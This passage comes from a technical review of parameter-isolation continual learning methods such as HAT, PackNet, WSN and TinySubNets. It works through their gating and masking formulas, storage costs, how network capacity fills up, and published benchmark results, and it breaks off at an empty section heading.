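For every task $t$, each unit $i$ in layer $l$ gets one trainable number $e_{l,i}^t$. The list of these numbers for a layer is called the task embedding. A gate turns each number into a value between 0 and 1:

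$$a_{l,i}^t = \sigma(s\,e_{l,i}^t), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The $e$ in the second formula is the usual mathematical constant. The network multiplies each unit's output by its gate, so a gate of 1 leaves the output unchanged and a gate of 0 switches the unit off. The positive number $s$ sets how sharply the gate changes between 0 and 1 as the embedding value changes. An embedding value of 0.5 gives a gate of 0.62 when $s$ is 1 and 0.993 when $s$ is 10. For an embedding value of −0.5, the same increase in $s$ lowers the gate from 0.38 to 0.007.

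A gate that jumped straight from 0 to 1 would give gradient descent no slope to follow, and a very sharp gate has almost the same problem. HAT therefore starts each pass through the training data with soft gates and makes them sharper batch by batch:

$$s = \frac{1}{s_{\max}} + \Big(s_{\max} - \frac{1}{s_{\max}}\Big)\frac{b-1}{B-1}$$

Here $b$ is the index of the current batch and $B$ is the number of batches in the pass. With the usual $s_{\max}$ of 400, every gate starts each pass near 0.5, and by the last batch nearly all are close to 0 or 1. At test time, $s$ stays at $s_{\max}$.

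In early trials the embeddings hardly moved, because this schedule weakened their gradients. Serrà and colleagues corrected for it by replacing the gradient $q$ of each embedding value with

$$q' = \frac{s_{\max}\,\sigma(e)\,[1-\sigma(e)]}{s\,\sigma(se)\,[1-\sigma(se)]}\;q$$

where $e$ now stands for the embedding value. The denominator removes the slope of the current gate, and the numerator substitutes the wider slope of a soft gate, scaled up by $s_{\max}$. Embedding values far from zero can then still change, even when the gate itself is sharp.

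### Cumulative attention and the price of a new unit

After each task, HAT updates a record of the units that any task so far has used. It takes the larger of the new gate and the old record for each unit:

$$a_{l,i}^{\le t} = \max\big(a_{l,i}^{t},\; a_{l,i}^{\le t-1}\big)$$

If task A used units 1 and 2 of a four-unit layer and task B uses units 2 and 3, HAT's record of used units changes from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1, 0). During later training, HAT uses this record to block changes to weights that connect two used units.

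Nothing so far stops the first task from switching on every unit, the same problem that led Fernando and colleagues to cap the size of PathNet's paths. HAT has no cap but adds a penalty $cR$ to the training error, where

$$R = \frac{\sum_{l,i} a_{l,i}^t\,\big(1 - a_{l,i}^{<t}\big)}{\sum_{l,i} \big(1 - a_{l,i}^{<t}\big)}$$

The factor $1 - a_{l,i}^{<t}$ is 1 for an unused unit and 0 for one that an earlier task has used, so only new units increase $R$. Suppose the layer's record is (1, 1, 0, 0). A task that uses just units 1 and 2 has $R = 0$. Adding unit 3 raises $R$ to 1/2, and adding unit 4 as well raises it to 1. A simpler penalty on all active units, old and new, gave slightly worse results.

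The denominator is the number of unused units, so each new unit adds more to the penalty as the network fills up. When only a quarter of the units are unused, switching on another adds four times as much as it did at the beginning. The penalty encourages late tasks to rely more on old units, whether or not those units suit them.

HAT has two settings, $s_{\max}$ and $c$. A high $s_{\max}$ makes the gates nearly binary and protects old tasks firmly, but may make it harder for the network to adapt to new ones. A low value leaves many gates between 0 and 1, so training can still change weights that old tasks partly use, which causes some forgetting. The setting $c$ controls how strongly training penalizes the use of new units. If it is too low, one task may use most of the network, and if it is too high, the task ends up with too few units for full accuracy.

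Serrà and colleagues found that HAT worked reasonably well for $s_{\max}$ between 25 and 800 and $c$ between 0.1 and 2.5, and used 400 and 0.75 in most experiments. They plotted these ranges for only one random task sequence. The same $c$ applies to every task, but tasks can use different numbers of units, because a hard task can gain enough accuracy from extra units to justify the penalty.

### HAT on eight image collections

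The main test used eight collections of small images, including digits, faces, traffic signs and photographs of objects, in ten random orders. Serrà and colleagues scored each task by

$$\rho = \frac{A - A_R}{A_J - A_R} - 1$$

where $A$ is the method's accuracy, $A_R$ that of random guessing, and $A_J$ that of a network trained jointly on all tasks so far. A score of 0 matches joint training, and −1 matches guessing. They call this a forgetting ratio, but it also falls when a network never learned the task well.

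| Method | After 2 tasks | After 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HAT | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Progressive networks | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| PathNet | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| EWC | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| Plain sequential training | −0.20 | −0.66 |

Progressive networks and PathNet cannot forget, so their losses come entirely from weaker learning. Each method had 7.1 million parameters. Progressive networks and PathNet had to divide these among the tasks in advance, while HAT could give each task a different share. PathNet's average is uncertain because its standard deviation over the ten runs was 0.23, compared with 0.01 for HAT. Serrà and colleagues did not test PackNet, which appeared while they were developing HAT.

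A separate experiment measured how small a subnetwork HAT finds for a single task when the sparsity penalty $c$ is raised to 1.5. Handwritten digits needed 1.2% of the weights, house numbers 3.1%, and CIFAR-100 21.4%. Accuracy fell from 52.7% to 49.1% on CIFAR-100 and by at most half a percentage point on the other seven datasets. PackNet, at its usual ratios, would have kept 25% or 50% of the weights for each dataset. HAT's sizes come from single tasks at double the usual penalty, so they don't show how much of the network each task would use in a sequence.

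HAT's masks are also very small. The test network has 4,544 gated units, so a task's mask takes about 570 bytes if each unit's gate value is rounded to 0 or 1. A mask with one bit for each of the 7.1 million weights would take almost 0.9 MB.

### Winning SubNetworks: a score for every weight

PackNet chooses individual weights after training, while HAT learns which whole units to use. *Forget-free Continual Learning with Winning Subnetworks* (Kang, Mina and colleagues, 2022) introduces Winning SubNetworks (WSN), a method that learns which individual weights to use. Its name comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which proposes that a large network contains small subnetworks, called winning tickets, that can perform as well as the whole network.

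Each weight has a second trainable number, its score. In every layer, WSN switches on the $c$ per cent of weights with the highest scores and switches off the rest. (This $c$ is a share of the layer, unlike HAT's price.) For each batch of training data on task $t$, the network computes its answer with the selected weights only. It then updates the weights $\theta$ and the scores, here called $v$, by separate rules:

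$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\odot(1 - M_{t-1}), \qquad v \leftarrow v - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}$$

$L$ is the error and $\eta$ the size of each training step. $M_{t-1}$ is a combined mask with a 1 for every weight selected for any earlier task, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The factor $1 - M_{t-1}$ blocks all changes to old weights. The score updates don't include this factor, so training can still change whether the new task uses an old weight.

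A small change in a score usually doesn't change which weights are selected, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the scores would normally go untrained. WSN uses the straight-through estimator, which leaves the selection step out of the gradient calculation. A weight's score then rises if a larger contribution from that weight would reduce the error.

For example, in a layer of ten weights with $c$ set to 30%, task A might select weights 1, 2 and 3, which WSN then freezes. If weights 2, 3 and 7 score highest for task B, it uses 2 and 3 at their old values and trains only 7, so the two tasks together use four weights instead of six. Task B also leaves out weight 1, which it would have to use under PackNet.

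Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-free Continual Learning with Soft-Winning SubNetworks*, argue that PackNet's compulsory reuse of frozen weights can bias what a new task learns. They also argue that when tasks share weights, size is a poor guide to which weights a task should use. A frozen weight has the same size for every task, so its size cannot indicate whether it suits the new one, but its score can change while the weight stays fixed. Learning weights and scores together also avoids PackNet's extra round of pruning and retraining. On a sequence of 40 TinyImageNet tasks, WSN trained in 0.89 hours and PackNet in 1.39.

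### What selective reuse costs in storage

WSN must record which tasks use each weight, because a task may skip a weight that an earlier task used, and a later task may select it again. PackNet's labels cannot record this. Kang and colleagues compress the masks with Huffman coding, which gives short codes to common patterns and long codes to rare ones. This reduces mask storage by about 78%, to 0.22 bits per weight for each task.

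They measure the capacity used, rather than the capacity left, by adding the share of weights in use to the storage for masks, as a percentage of the original network. PackNet exceeds 100% on several of their benchmarks. But the published figures appear to include one uncompressed mask bit per weight for every task, although PackNet needs only one label per weight. The fifth column of the table corrects for this by counting the labels instead.

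| Benchmark and number of tasks | PackNet accuracy (%) | WSN accuracy (%) | PackNet storage, published (%) | PackNet storage, with labels (%) | WSN storage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five image collections, 5 | 92.81 | 93.41 | 83 | 77 | 86 |
| CIFAR-100 in related groups, 20 | 58.78 | 61.79 | 127 | 80 | 81 |
| TinyImageNet, 40 | 55.46 | 71.96 | 189 | 82 | 49 |
| Omniglot characters, 100 | 30.70 | 87.28 | 399 | 109 | 80 |

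With labels, PackNet takes slightly less storage than WSN on the two shorter sequences. WSN still takes much less on the longer ones because it uses far fewer weights, even though WSN's masks take more bits per weight than PackNet's labels. With 100 tasks, the masks take 22 bits per weight and the labels take 7. Masks account for about 69 of the 80 points of WSN's storage on Omniglot.

The gain in accuracy is also largest on the longer sequences. Kang and colleagues attribute the Omniglot result to WSN's reuse of old weights and classify PackNet as a method without reuse. But in Mallya and Lazebnik's PackNet algorithm, each task uses all earlier weights, and Kang and colleagues themselves describe this as forced reuse. A better explanation seems to be that late tasks in PackNet have too few free weights and must use a growing number of old ones.

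The designer sets $c$, the percentage of weights used for each task, because WSN doesn't learn it. The best value in these experiments ranged from 5% on Omniglot to 50% on the first two benchmarks. On TinyImageNet, accuracy rose from 68.72% at $c$ = 3% to 71.96% at 10%, then fell to 67.18% at 70%, where storage exceeded the size of the original network.

HAT appears in only one of these comparisons, the one on the five image collections. Its average accuracy was 91.32%, lower than that of PackNet and WSN, and it had about three points of forgetting while they had none. Kang and colleagues copied HAT's result from an earlier paper, so this is weak evidence that freezing weights is better than freezing units.

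### Removing weights that carry little information

WSN takes the same share of weights from every layer, although the layers differ greatly in size and function. The method in *Towards Redundancy-Free Sub-networks in Continual Learning* instead learns how much of each layer to keep during training. It uses the information bottleneck principle, which holds that each layer should pass on only the information from its input that is needed for the answer.

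During training, the method multiplies every weight by a random factor with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both trainable. It adds to the training error a penalty of

$$\gamma_l \log\Big(1 + \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

for each weight, where $\gamma_l$ sets the strength of the penalty in layer $l$. The penalty is small when random noise drowns out the weight's contribution, so training makes a weight reliable only if this helps the task. When training ends, the method keeps the weights for which $\mu^2/\sigma^2$ is greater than 1. A weight with $\mu = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.2$ has a ratio of 16 and stays, while one with $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ has a ratio of 0.04 and goes.

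The logarithm separates useful weights from useless ones. Lowering a ratio of 16 by a small amount reduces the penalty only about a sixteenth as much as lowering a ratio of 0.04 by the same amount. Training therefore pushes weak weights toward zero and leaves strong ones almost unchanged.

Every 50 passes through the data, the method also adjusts $\gamma_l$. It counts how many independent patterns account for 97% of the variation in the layer's outputs and divides this count by the number of channels. Users therefore don't have to choose a pruning ratio for each layer, though they still have to choose the 97% threshold.

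With ResNet-18 on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, the method averaged 88.15% accuracy, against 86.47% for WSN, and its subnetworks had 70% fewer weights. On ten TinyImageNet tasks it reached 52.38%, against 49.36%. But in these experiments WSN had to keep 50% of the weights in every layer, well above the share that worked best for it on TinyImageNet in Kang and colleagues' tests. Some of the reduction in weights may therefore reflect the high share set for WSN.

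The method's accuracy depends on resetting weights as well as removing them. Before each new task, the method gives new random values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to all weights that no earlier task selected. Without this reset, accuracy fell to 86.53% on CIFAR-100 and 49.49% on TinyImageNet, close to the level of WSN. PathNet also needed to reset its unused modules before the second task. Both results suggest that values left over from an old task can make a new one harder to learn.

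Using fewer weights does not necessarily reduce storage. For each task, the method stores the mask as well as $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for every selected weight. The paper calls this extra storage negligible because the subnetworks are small. But if a task selects 5% of the weights, storing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would add 10% to the size of the network, more than three times as much as an uncompressed mask.

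### Fewer bits for each weight

A network can also save storage by representing each weight less precisely. *TinySubNets* (Pietroń, Faber and colleagues, 2024; presented at AAAI 2025) combines this with learned masks like those of WSN. It groups each layer's weights into clusters of similar values and replaces each weight with the number of its cluster. A short table, called a codebook, lists the value for each cluster. With sixteen clusters, each weight takes 4 bits instead of 32, and the method adds bits until the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

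After training on a task, TinySubNets tries to prune a little further without retraining. It picks a layer, removes another 1% of the weights and computes

$$0.95 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.05 \times \text{share of weights unused}$$

The method keeps the change if this sum rises and reverses it otherwise. It therefore accepts an accuracy loss of at most 0.05 points for each additional percentage point of unused weights. On the five image collections, this step cut storage from 30.62% to 24.68% of the original network.

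The full version also stores sample images from each task to measure how different the tasks are. A new task shares weights with the most similar earlier one. If none is similar enough, the new task gets its own bits within the 32 that each weight normally occupies, so one position in the network can hold different values for different tasks. A simpler version stores no images and keeps only one value for each weight.

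| Benchmark | WSN accuracy (%) | WSN storage (%) | Simple version, accuracy (%) | Simple version, storage (%) | Full version, accuracy (%) | Full version, storage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits, 10 tasks | 96.41 | 77.73 | 96.63 | 22.65 | 97.14 | 37.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 76.38 | 99.13 | 75.21 | 17.62 | 77.27 | 41.92 |
| Five image collections, 5 tasks | 93.41 | 86.10 | 91.80 | 24.68 | 93.76 | 40.08 |
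| TinyImageNet, 40 tasks | 71.96 | 48.65 | 79.81 | 32.15 | 80.10 | 93.6 |

The simple version cuts storage by between a third and more than four fifths, and loses at most 1.6 points of accuracy. On TinyImageNet it gains almost 8 points. The WSN figures are identical to those Kang and colleagues published, so differences in training may explain part of this gain. The full version is the most accurate in every row, but on TinyImageNet it needs nearly three times the storage of the simple version for an extra 0.3 points.

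A network can use little storage and still have few weights left for later tasks. A weight stored in 4 bits counts as an eighth of a weight in these storage figures, but later tasks still cannot train it. On CIFAR-100, storage was 17.62%, but only 11.68% of the weights remained unassigned. Most of the saving comes from storing the used weights in fewer bits, but using too few lowers accuracy. On TinyImageNet, accuracy was 77.16% with 4 bits and 68.01% with 3.

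Sharing weights doesn't always help either. Ada-QPacknet, an earlier method by Pietroń and colleagues, also prunes weights and stores the rest in fewer bits, but its tasks don't share weights. It scored 94.1% on the five image collections, more than either version of TinySubNets. These collections have less in common than the tasks in the other benchmarks, and Pietroń and colleagues expect TinySubNets to have trouble finding useful shared weights when tasks differ greatly.

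With the weights compressed this far, masks take up much of the remaining storage. On CIFAR-100, the masks take up 12.5% of the original network's size and the weights 5.49%. On TinyImageNet, the masks take up 20% and the weights 12.5%. The table lists what each method stores for a task besides its output layer.

| Method | Unit of freezing | Who or what sets the budget | Storage per task |
|---|---|---|---|
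| PathNet | Module | The designer, through a maximum number of modules per layer | A short list of module numbers |
| PackNet | Weight | The designer, through a pruning ratio | No separate mask; one label of $\log_2 N$ bits per weight serves all $N$ tasks |
| HAT | Neuron or filter | Training, at a price per new unit that the designer sets | One gate value per unit |
| WSN | Weight | The designer, through a fixed share of each layer | About 0.22 bits per weight after compression |
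| Information-bottleneck method | Weight | Training, separately for each layer | One mask bit per weight, plus two numbers for each selected weight |
| TinySubNets | Weight, usually stored in 4 or 5 bits | The designer sets a starting share, and further pruning reduces it | About 0.2 to 0.6 bits per weight after compression, plus a small codebook |

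## How much capacity remains after each task

How fast a network fills up depends on the size of each task's subnetwork and on how many of its weights were already frozen. Remaining capacity is easiest to calculate for PackNet, because each task keeps a fixed share of the weights that are free when its training starts.

### A share of the free weights or a share of the whole

Suppose each task keeps a share $k$ of the free weights. The first task leaves $1-k$ of the network, the second leaves the same fraction of what remained, and after $t$ tasks the capacity is

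$$C_t = (1-k)^t$$

If each task keeps a fraction $k$ of the parameters that are still free, task $t$ freezes $k(1-k)^{t-1}$ of the network. Each task therefore gets fewer parameters than the one before, as noted in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a study of radar signals. With PackNet's usual pruning ratio of 75%, $k$ is 0.25, so the first task keeps 25% of the network and the tenth keeps 1.9%.

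If each task instead keeps a share $k$ of the whole network, the remaining capacity after $t$ tasks is $1-kt$, and the network is full after $1/k$ tasks. Malagón and colleagues ran PackNet this way, freezing $1/N$ of the parameters after each of $N$ tasks, so that none were left to train after the last. Equal shares require a different pruning ratio for each task. In a sequence of ten, the first task keeps a tenth of the free weights, the sixth keeps a fifth, and the tenth keeps all of them.

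The table gives the percentage of the network that is still free under each rule.

| Tasks learned | Each keeps 50% of the free weights | Each keeps 25% of the free weights | Each keeps 10% of the free weights | Each keeps 10% of the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 25 | 56 | 81 | 80 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 24 | 59 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 35 | 0 |
| 20 | under 0.01 | 0.3 | 12 | – |
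| 40 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 1.5 | – |

Giving each task an equal share of capacity requires knowing the number of tasks in advance, as does the method in *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates*. Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *AdaHAT*, object that this number may be unknown in a real system. A setting that suits the planned tasks can leave too little capacity if more tasks follow.

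In PackNet's main experiment, Mallya and Lazebnik trained VGG-16 on ImageNet and then pruned half of the roughly 134 million weights in the pruned layers, which left 67 million free. Each added task kept a quarter of the weights that were still free. The first kept 16.75 million and left 50.25 million, and the second kept about 12.6 million and left a little over 37 million for the third. After three added tasks, about 28 million weights, or 21% of the total, would still have been free, so the experiment did not come close to using up the network's capacity.

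### How much room overlap can save

In PackNet, each task must use all the weights frozen for earlier tasks, so the pruning ratio alone determines how much capacity remains. In PathNet and in methods with learned masks, a task can reuse only some of the frozen parts, so the remaining capacity depends on how much the parts used by different tasks overlap.

PathNet's MNIST grid had ten modules per layer, and each path could use up to three of them. Fernando and colleagues trained only two tasks in sequence, but the remaining capacity can be calculated for longer sequences. If each path uses three new modules per layer, three tasks occupy nine of the ten, and a fourth can train only the one left. If each path instead uses three different modules chosen at random, it has a 70% chance of leaving out any given module. The expected free share after $t$ tasks is then $0.7^t$, which is 49% after two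 tasks, 34% after three and 17% after five. If all tasks use the same three modules, 70% of the layer stays free however many tasks there are.

The same three cases apply to any method in which each task uses a share $c$ of the network:

- With no overlap, the capacity after $t$ tasks is $1-ct$, until it reaches zero.
- With random overlap, it is $(1-c)^t$ on average.
- With complete overlap, it is $1-c$.

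The WSN experiments described in the previous section show how much these cases can differ. Each of the 40 TinyImageNet tasks used 10% of the weights. Without overlap, the network would have been full after ten tasks, and with random overlap, 1.5% of the weights would have remained free after all 40. Total storage was actually 49% of the original network, including about 27 percentage points for the compressed masks, so the 40 tasks together used only a little over a fifth of the weights. The same calculation for 100 Omniglot tasks, each using 5% of the weights, gives about 11%.

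WSN's scores must have selected many of the same weights repeatedly. So even when each task uses a small share of the weights, it is hard to predict when a network will fill up without knowing how much the tasks overlap. Both sequences consist of tasks drawn from a single image collection, which makes reusing weights easier than with unrelated tasks.

### Later tasks had higher error

Mallya and Lazebnik tested how a task's place in the sequence affects its error by training a network on bird, car and flower classification after ImageNet, with each task placed first, second and third. The error on car models was 16.00% when that task came first, 18.34% when it came second and 19.91% when it came third. Moving a task from first to third place raised its error by an average of 3 percentage points across the three tasks.

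Late tasks can keep fewer weights of their own, but this does not seem to explain the car task's higher error in third place. The task kept about 9.4 million weights there, compared with 16.75 million in first place. In the 90% pruning test described in the previous section, cars came first and kept only about 6.7 million weights, yet the error was 17.84%, still lower than in third place.

Two other differences could explain this, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. When the car task came first, the network had 67 million free weights to train before pruning, so pruning could select the final weights from a larger set. When it came third, the network had fewer than 38 million free weights, and it also had to use the 29 million weights frozen for birds and flowers, whether or not they suited cars.

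Based on these results, Mallya and Lazebnik recommend adding the most difficult or least related task first when the order can be chosen. De Lange and colleagues found the opposite for PackNet's average accuracy. They split Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, into ten tasks of 20 classes each and trained four networks on them in three orders.

| Network | Easy to hard (%) | Random order (%) | Hard to easy (%) |
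|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million parameters | 49.21 | 46.68 | 44.42 |
| 3.5 million parameters | 50.57 | 49.13 | 43.17 |
| 9.0 million, wider layers | 47.37 | 47.64 | 45.53 |
| 6.6 million, more layers | 34.56 | 35.54 | 30.73 |

De Lange and colleagues judge that starting with easy tasks helps relatively little, and that task order has an insignificant effect across all the methods they tested. But on the second network, PackNet's results differ by 7.4 points between task orders, which is more than its lead over the next-best method.

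The two findings can both be true, because Mallya and Lazebnik tracked one task at a time while De Lange and colleagues averaged over the whole sequence. A hard task may gain from going first while the other nine together lose more than it gains. Mallya and Lazebnik also started from a network trained on ImageNet, whereas De Lange and colleagues started from random weights, so their network had to learn the basic features for all later tasks from the first one.

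The way De Lange and colleagues set the pruning ratio may also matter. They started at 90% and multiplied the ratio by 0.9 until PackNet's accuracy on the current task reached at least 80% of that of unrestricted fine-tuning. They carried the reduced ratio over to later tasks. A hard first task could therefore make every later task keep a larger share of the free weights and fill the network sooner. The published accuracies fit this explanation but don't test it.

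### Eight and ten tasks in networks of equal size

Serrà and colleagues compared HAT with other methods on eight tasks, giving every method 7.1 million parameters. They measured performance with the forgetting ratio, which is 0 when a method matches joint training and −1 when it matches random guessing. PathNet's average ratio fell from −0.02 after one task to −0.17 after eight. Because PathNet cannot forget, it must have learned the later tasks less well than the first.

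The published averages give a rough estimate of how well each method learned the later tasks. Multiplying the average after eight tasks by eight gives the total, and subtracting the total after four tasks leaves the total for the last four. The table gives results for the eight image collections and for a second sequence of ten tasks, made from groups of classes in the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The calculation ignores small changes in the joint-training reference as tasks are added. For HAT, it also counts any slight forgetting of early tasks against the later ones.

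| Method | Eight collections, tasks 1–4 | Eight collections, tasks 5–8 | CIFAR groups, tasks 1–5 | CIFAR groups, tasks 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Progressive networks | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| PathNet | −0.12 | −0.22 | −0.24 | −0.46 |

PathNet learned the second half of each sequence much worse than the first half. Progressive networks did poorly from the start but did not decline. Serrà and colleagues attribute both results to fixing the division of capacity in advance. Each column of a progressive network received only a small part of the 7.1 million parameters, which hurt the first tasks most because later columns also took input from all the earlier ones.

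A likely reason PathNet got worse over time is that its later paths contained more frozen modules, as the arithmetic for random paths would suggest, and so had fewer parameters to train. A fixed division alone doesn't explain the decline. However, PathNet's results varied widely between runs on both sequences, with a standard deviation of 0.28 after the ten CIFAR tasks.

After all ten CIFAR tasks, PathNet averaged −0.35, below the −0.30 of plain sequential training. EWC scored −0.18, slightly better than progressive networks at −0.21, and HAT scored −0.09. PathNet and progressive networks guarantee that earlier tasks are not forgotten, while EWC's penalty allows some forgetting. They still did worse than EWC on this sequence of related tasks, because they lost more performance when learning each task than EWC later lost through forgetting.

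HAT's advantage probably comes from tasks needing very different amounts of capacity. In the single-task tests from the previous section, the subnetworks ranged from 1.2% of the weights for handwritten digits to 21.4% for CIFAR-100. The eight sizes add up to 71.5%, so all eight tasks would fit into one network without sharing weights. Three tasks (CIFAR-100, faces and CIFAR-10) account for 56 of the 71.5 percentage points.

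A fixed ratio cannot match such differences in how much capacity tasks need. If each task kept 25% of the weights still free, the first would get 25% of the network and the eighth 3.3%. Handwritten digits, if trained first, would get about twenty times the weights they need. CIFAR-100, if trained last, would get less than a sixth of what it needs and would depend on frozen weights for the rest.

### HAT can fill the first layer long before the rest

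Judging remaining capacity from the total of 71.5% also assumes that free weights are available in the layers where a task needs them. Serrà and colleagues tracked the use of each layer and found that the early layers filled completely while later layers kept more than 20% free. De Lange and colleagues examined this imbalance in detail and found it severe enough to leave HAT out of two of their three main comparisons.

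HAT's loss of free capacity was clearest in a network with 20 convolutional layers. The first two Tiny ImageNet tasks used more than 80% of the first layer, and almost none of it was free after the third. HAT's final average accuracy on the ten tasks was 8.06%, compared with 5% for guessing. PackNet reached 35.54% with the same network and task order. In a network with only six convolutional layers, HAT's first layer did not fill until the tenth task, its other layers stayed between 50% and 80% free, and its accuracy was 44.19%.

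The first layer fills up sooner than later layers, partly because HAT freezes a weight between two layers only if earlier tasks have used the units at both ends. If they have used half the units in each of two neighbouring layers, about a quarter of the weights between these layers are frozen. Image pixels have no gates, so a first-layer weight is frozen as soon as a task uses the unit it feeds, and using half the units freezes half the weights. First layers are also narrow (64 filters in these Tiny ImageNet networks), and the simple edges and colours they detect are useful for almost any image task.

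De Lange and colleagues tried to leave more capacity free by raising $c$, the penalty for using a new unit. The table shows the effect after a single task. Besides Tiny ImageNet, they used iNaturalist, which contains wildlife photographs divided into ten groups of species, and a sequence of eight very different datasets that runs from flowers to house numbers. The Tiny ImageNet network in the table has 3.5 million parameters. The tests in the other two rows used AlexNet, which has 57 million.

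| First task from | Price $c$ | Whole network still free (%) | Fullest layer still free (%) | Accuracy on the task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 2.5 | 63.8 | 17.2 | 52.40 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.5 | 92.1 | 39.1 | 49.95 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5 | 15.0 | 4.7 | 40.92 |
| iNaturalist | 17.5 | 42.6 | 6.2 | 42.78 |
| iNaturalist | 70 | 75.2 | 37.5 | 36.82 |
| Eight different datasets | 2.5 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 39.75 |
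| Eight different datasets | 25 | 15.3 | 5.9 | 46.51 |
| Eight different datasets | 120 | 32.0 | 14.1 | 41.99 |

On Tiny ImageNet, a larger penalty on capacity use freed most of the network but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. On iNaturalist, a penalty seven times as large almost tripled the total free share without lowering accuracy, but the free share of the fullest layer rose only from 4.7% to 6.2%. Freeing more than a third of that layer required a penalty of 70, which lowered accuracy by about 4 points. On the eight different datasets, one task used at least two thirds of the network at every penalty. In both of these harder sequences, the next few tasks used up the capacity that remained after the first.

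Lowering $s_{\max}$, which sets how sharply the gates switch, did not help either. A lower value should make old weights slightly trainable again, but the gates were so close to 0 and 1 that small reductions had little effect. Large reductions unfroze the old tasks' units all at once, and the network forgot those tasks.

PackNet avoids the imbalance by removing the same share of weights from every layer. It had the highest average accuracy in the three main comparisons, which had eight to ten tasks each. On the eight different datasets, its best result was 64.88%, compared with 45.72% for the best penalty method. Its cruder budget worked better here because it guaranteed every task some free weights in the first layer.

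### Forty similar tasks and then a different one

The number of tasks that PackNet can learn before it fills up depends on the pruning ratio, not the size of the network. De Lange and colleagues found that a network with 0.6 million parameters scored only 2.5 points lower than one with 3.5 million. To reach saturation, they therefore kept the 3.5-million-parameter network and divided Tiny ImageNet into 40 tasks instead of ten. Each task had five classes and 2,000 training images.

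During the first task, De Lange and colleagues' procedure lowered the pruning ratio twice, from 90% to 72.9%, so each task kept 27.1% of the free weights. After 11 tasks, the formula gives a remaining capacity of $0.729^{11}$, or 3.1%, and they describe the network as saturated from that point.

According to the formula, task 12 had about 108,000 free weights and task 20 had fewer than 9,000. From task 24 on, each task's new output layer had about 2,600 parameters, more than the number of weights still free in the rest of the network. After 40 tasks, about 11 of the 3.5 million weights would have remained free.

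PackNet lost little accuracy. Its average accuracy after all 40 tasks was 67.52%, slightly higher than that of every other sequential method in the comparison. iCaRL, which replays stored images, was ahead for a while, with 70.32% to PackNet's 68.80% after task 21. De Lange and colleagues suggest that the tasks were similar enough for PackNet to solve the late ones with weights it had frozen for the early ones.

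They then added a 41st task, recognising digits in photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Random guessing among the ten digits would be right about 10% of the time.

| Method | Average after 40 tasks (%) | Accuracy on SVHN (%) | Average after 41 tasks (%) | Forgetting after 41 tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 67.52 | 26.62 | 66.52 | 0.00 |
| HAT | 63.30 | 81.40 | 63.71 | 0.03 |
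| iCaRL (replay) | 67.10 | 82.27 | 61.88 | 7.08 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 64.03 | 88.54 | 61.19 | 6.96 |
| MAS (penalty) | 60.43 | 88.41 | 35.91 | 33.44 |
| Fine-tuning | 24.15 | 93.68 | 22.38 | 52.08 |
| Joint training | 79.40 | 92.76 | 76.71 | – |

PackNet misclassified almost three quarters of the house numbers in SVHN, although the same network learns the task easily when its weights are free to change. Almost no free weights remained for SVHN, so lowering the pruning ratio to keep a larger share of them could not help. In effect, PackNet had to learn SVHN with a new output layer on top of features from Tiny ImageNet.

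MAS, which like EWC penalises changes to important weights, learned the SVHN digits well only with a weaker penalty, which lowered its average over all tasks from 60.43% to 35.91%. Replay and Learning without Forgetting also learned SVHN well, but each lost about 7 points on old tasks. HAT reached 81.40% on SVHN and lost almost nothing on old tasks.

HAT's first convolutional layer had been full since the sixth task, but its first fully connected layer still had 18.8% of its capacity free. De Lange and colleagues think HAT reused the early layers efficiently and trained the later ones for the digits. The imbalance that badly hurt HAT's performance on the very different datasets was therefore harmless here, or even useful. HAT can apparently recognize digits using edge detectors trained on photographs, while the other datasets needed new low-level features.

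### How much the result depends on the set-up

Average accuracy did not show that the network was full. PackNet still had the highest average after 40 tasks, and its failure on SVHN lowered that average by only one point because SVHN was just one of 41 tasks. Detecting saturation requires measuring accuracy on the newest task separately, preferably with a task unlike the earlier ones.

How soon the network saturates depends on the pruning ratio. If PackNet had kept its initial ratio of 90%, the remaining capacity after 40 tasks would have been 1.5%, or about 52,000 weights. It would have reached the level that De Lange and colleagues call saturated after 33 tasks instead of 11. The 72.9% ratio it used instead came from a rule applied only to the first task, which had to reach 80% of the accuracy of fine-tuning. A looser rule would have left more room for SVHN but somewhat lowered the accuracy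 of each Tiny ImageNet task.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Forty random groups of classes from one collection share most of their visual features, so a network with no free weights loses unusually little accuracy on new groups. With forty unrelated tasks, accuracy would probably have dropped soon after task 11. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is a harder test because it differs from all the earlier tasks. It was trained only at the end, so the result shows only that accuracy had become very low by then. Training it as task 5, 12 or 20 would have shown how accuracy declines as free weights run out.

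PackNet may have failed on SVHN partly because it had to run the task through every weight frozen for the previous 40 tasks, and not only because it had few free weights. A method that could switch off some of those frozen weights might have scored higher with equally few free weights. HAT can do this, but it also had free weights in its later layers, so comparing it with PackNet cannot show which advantage mattered more.

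### Longer sequences in 2025 and 2026

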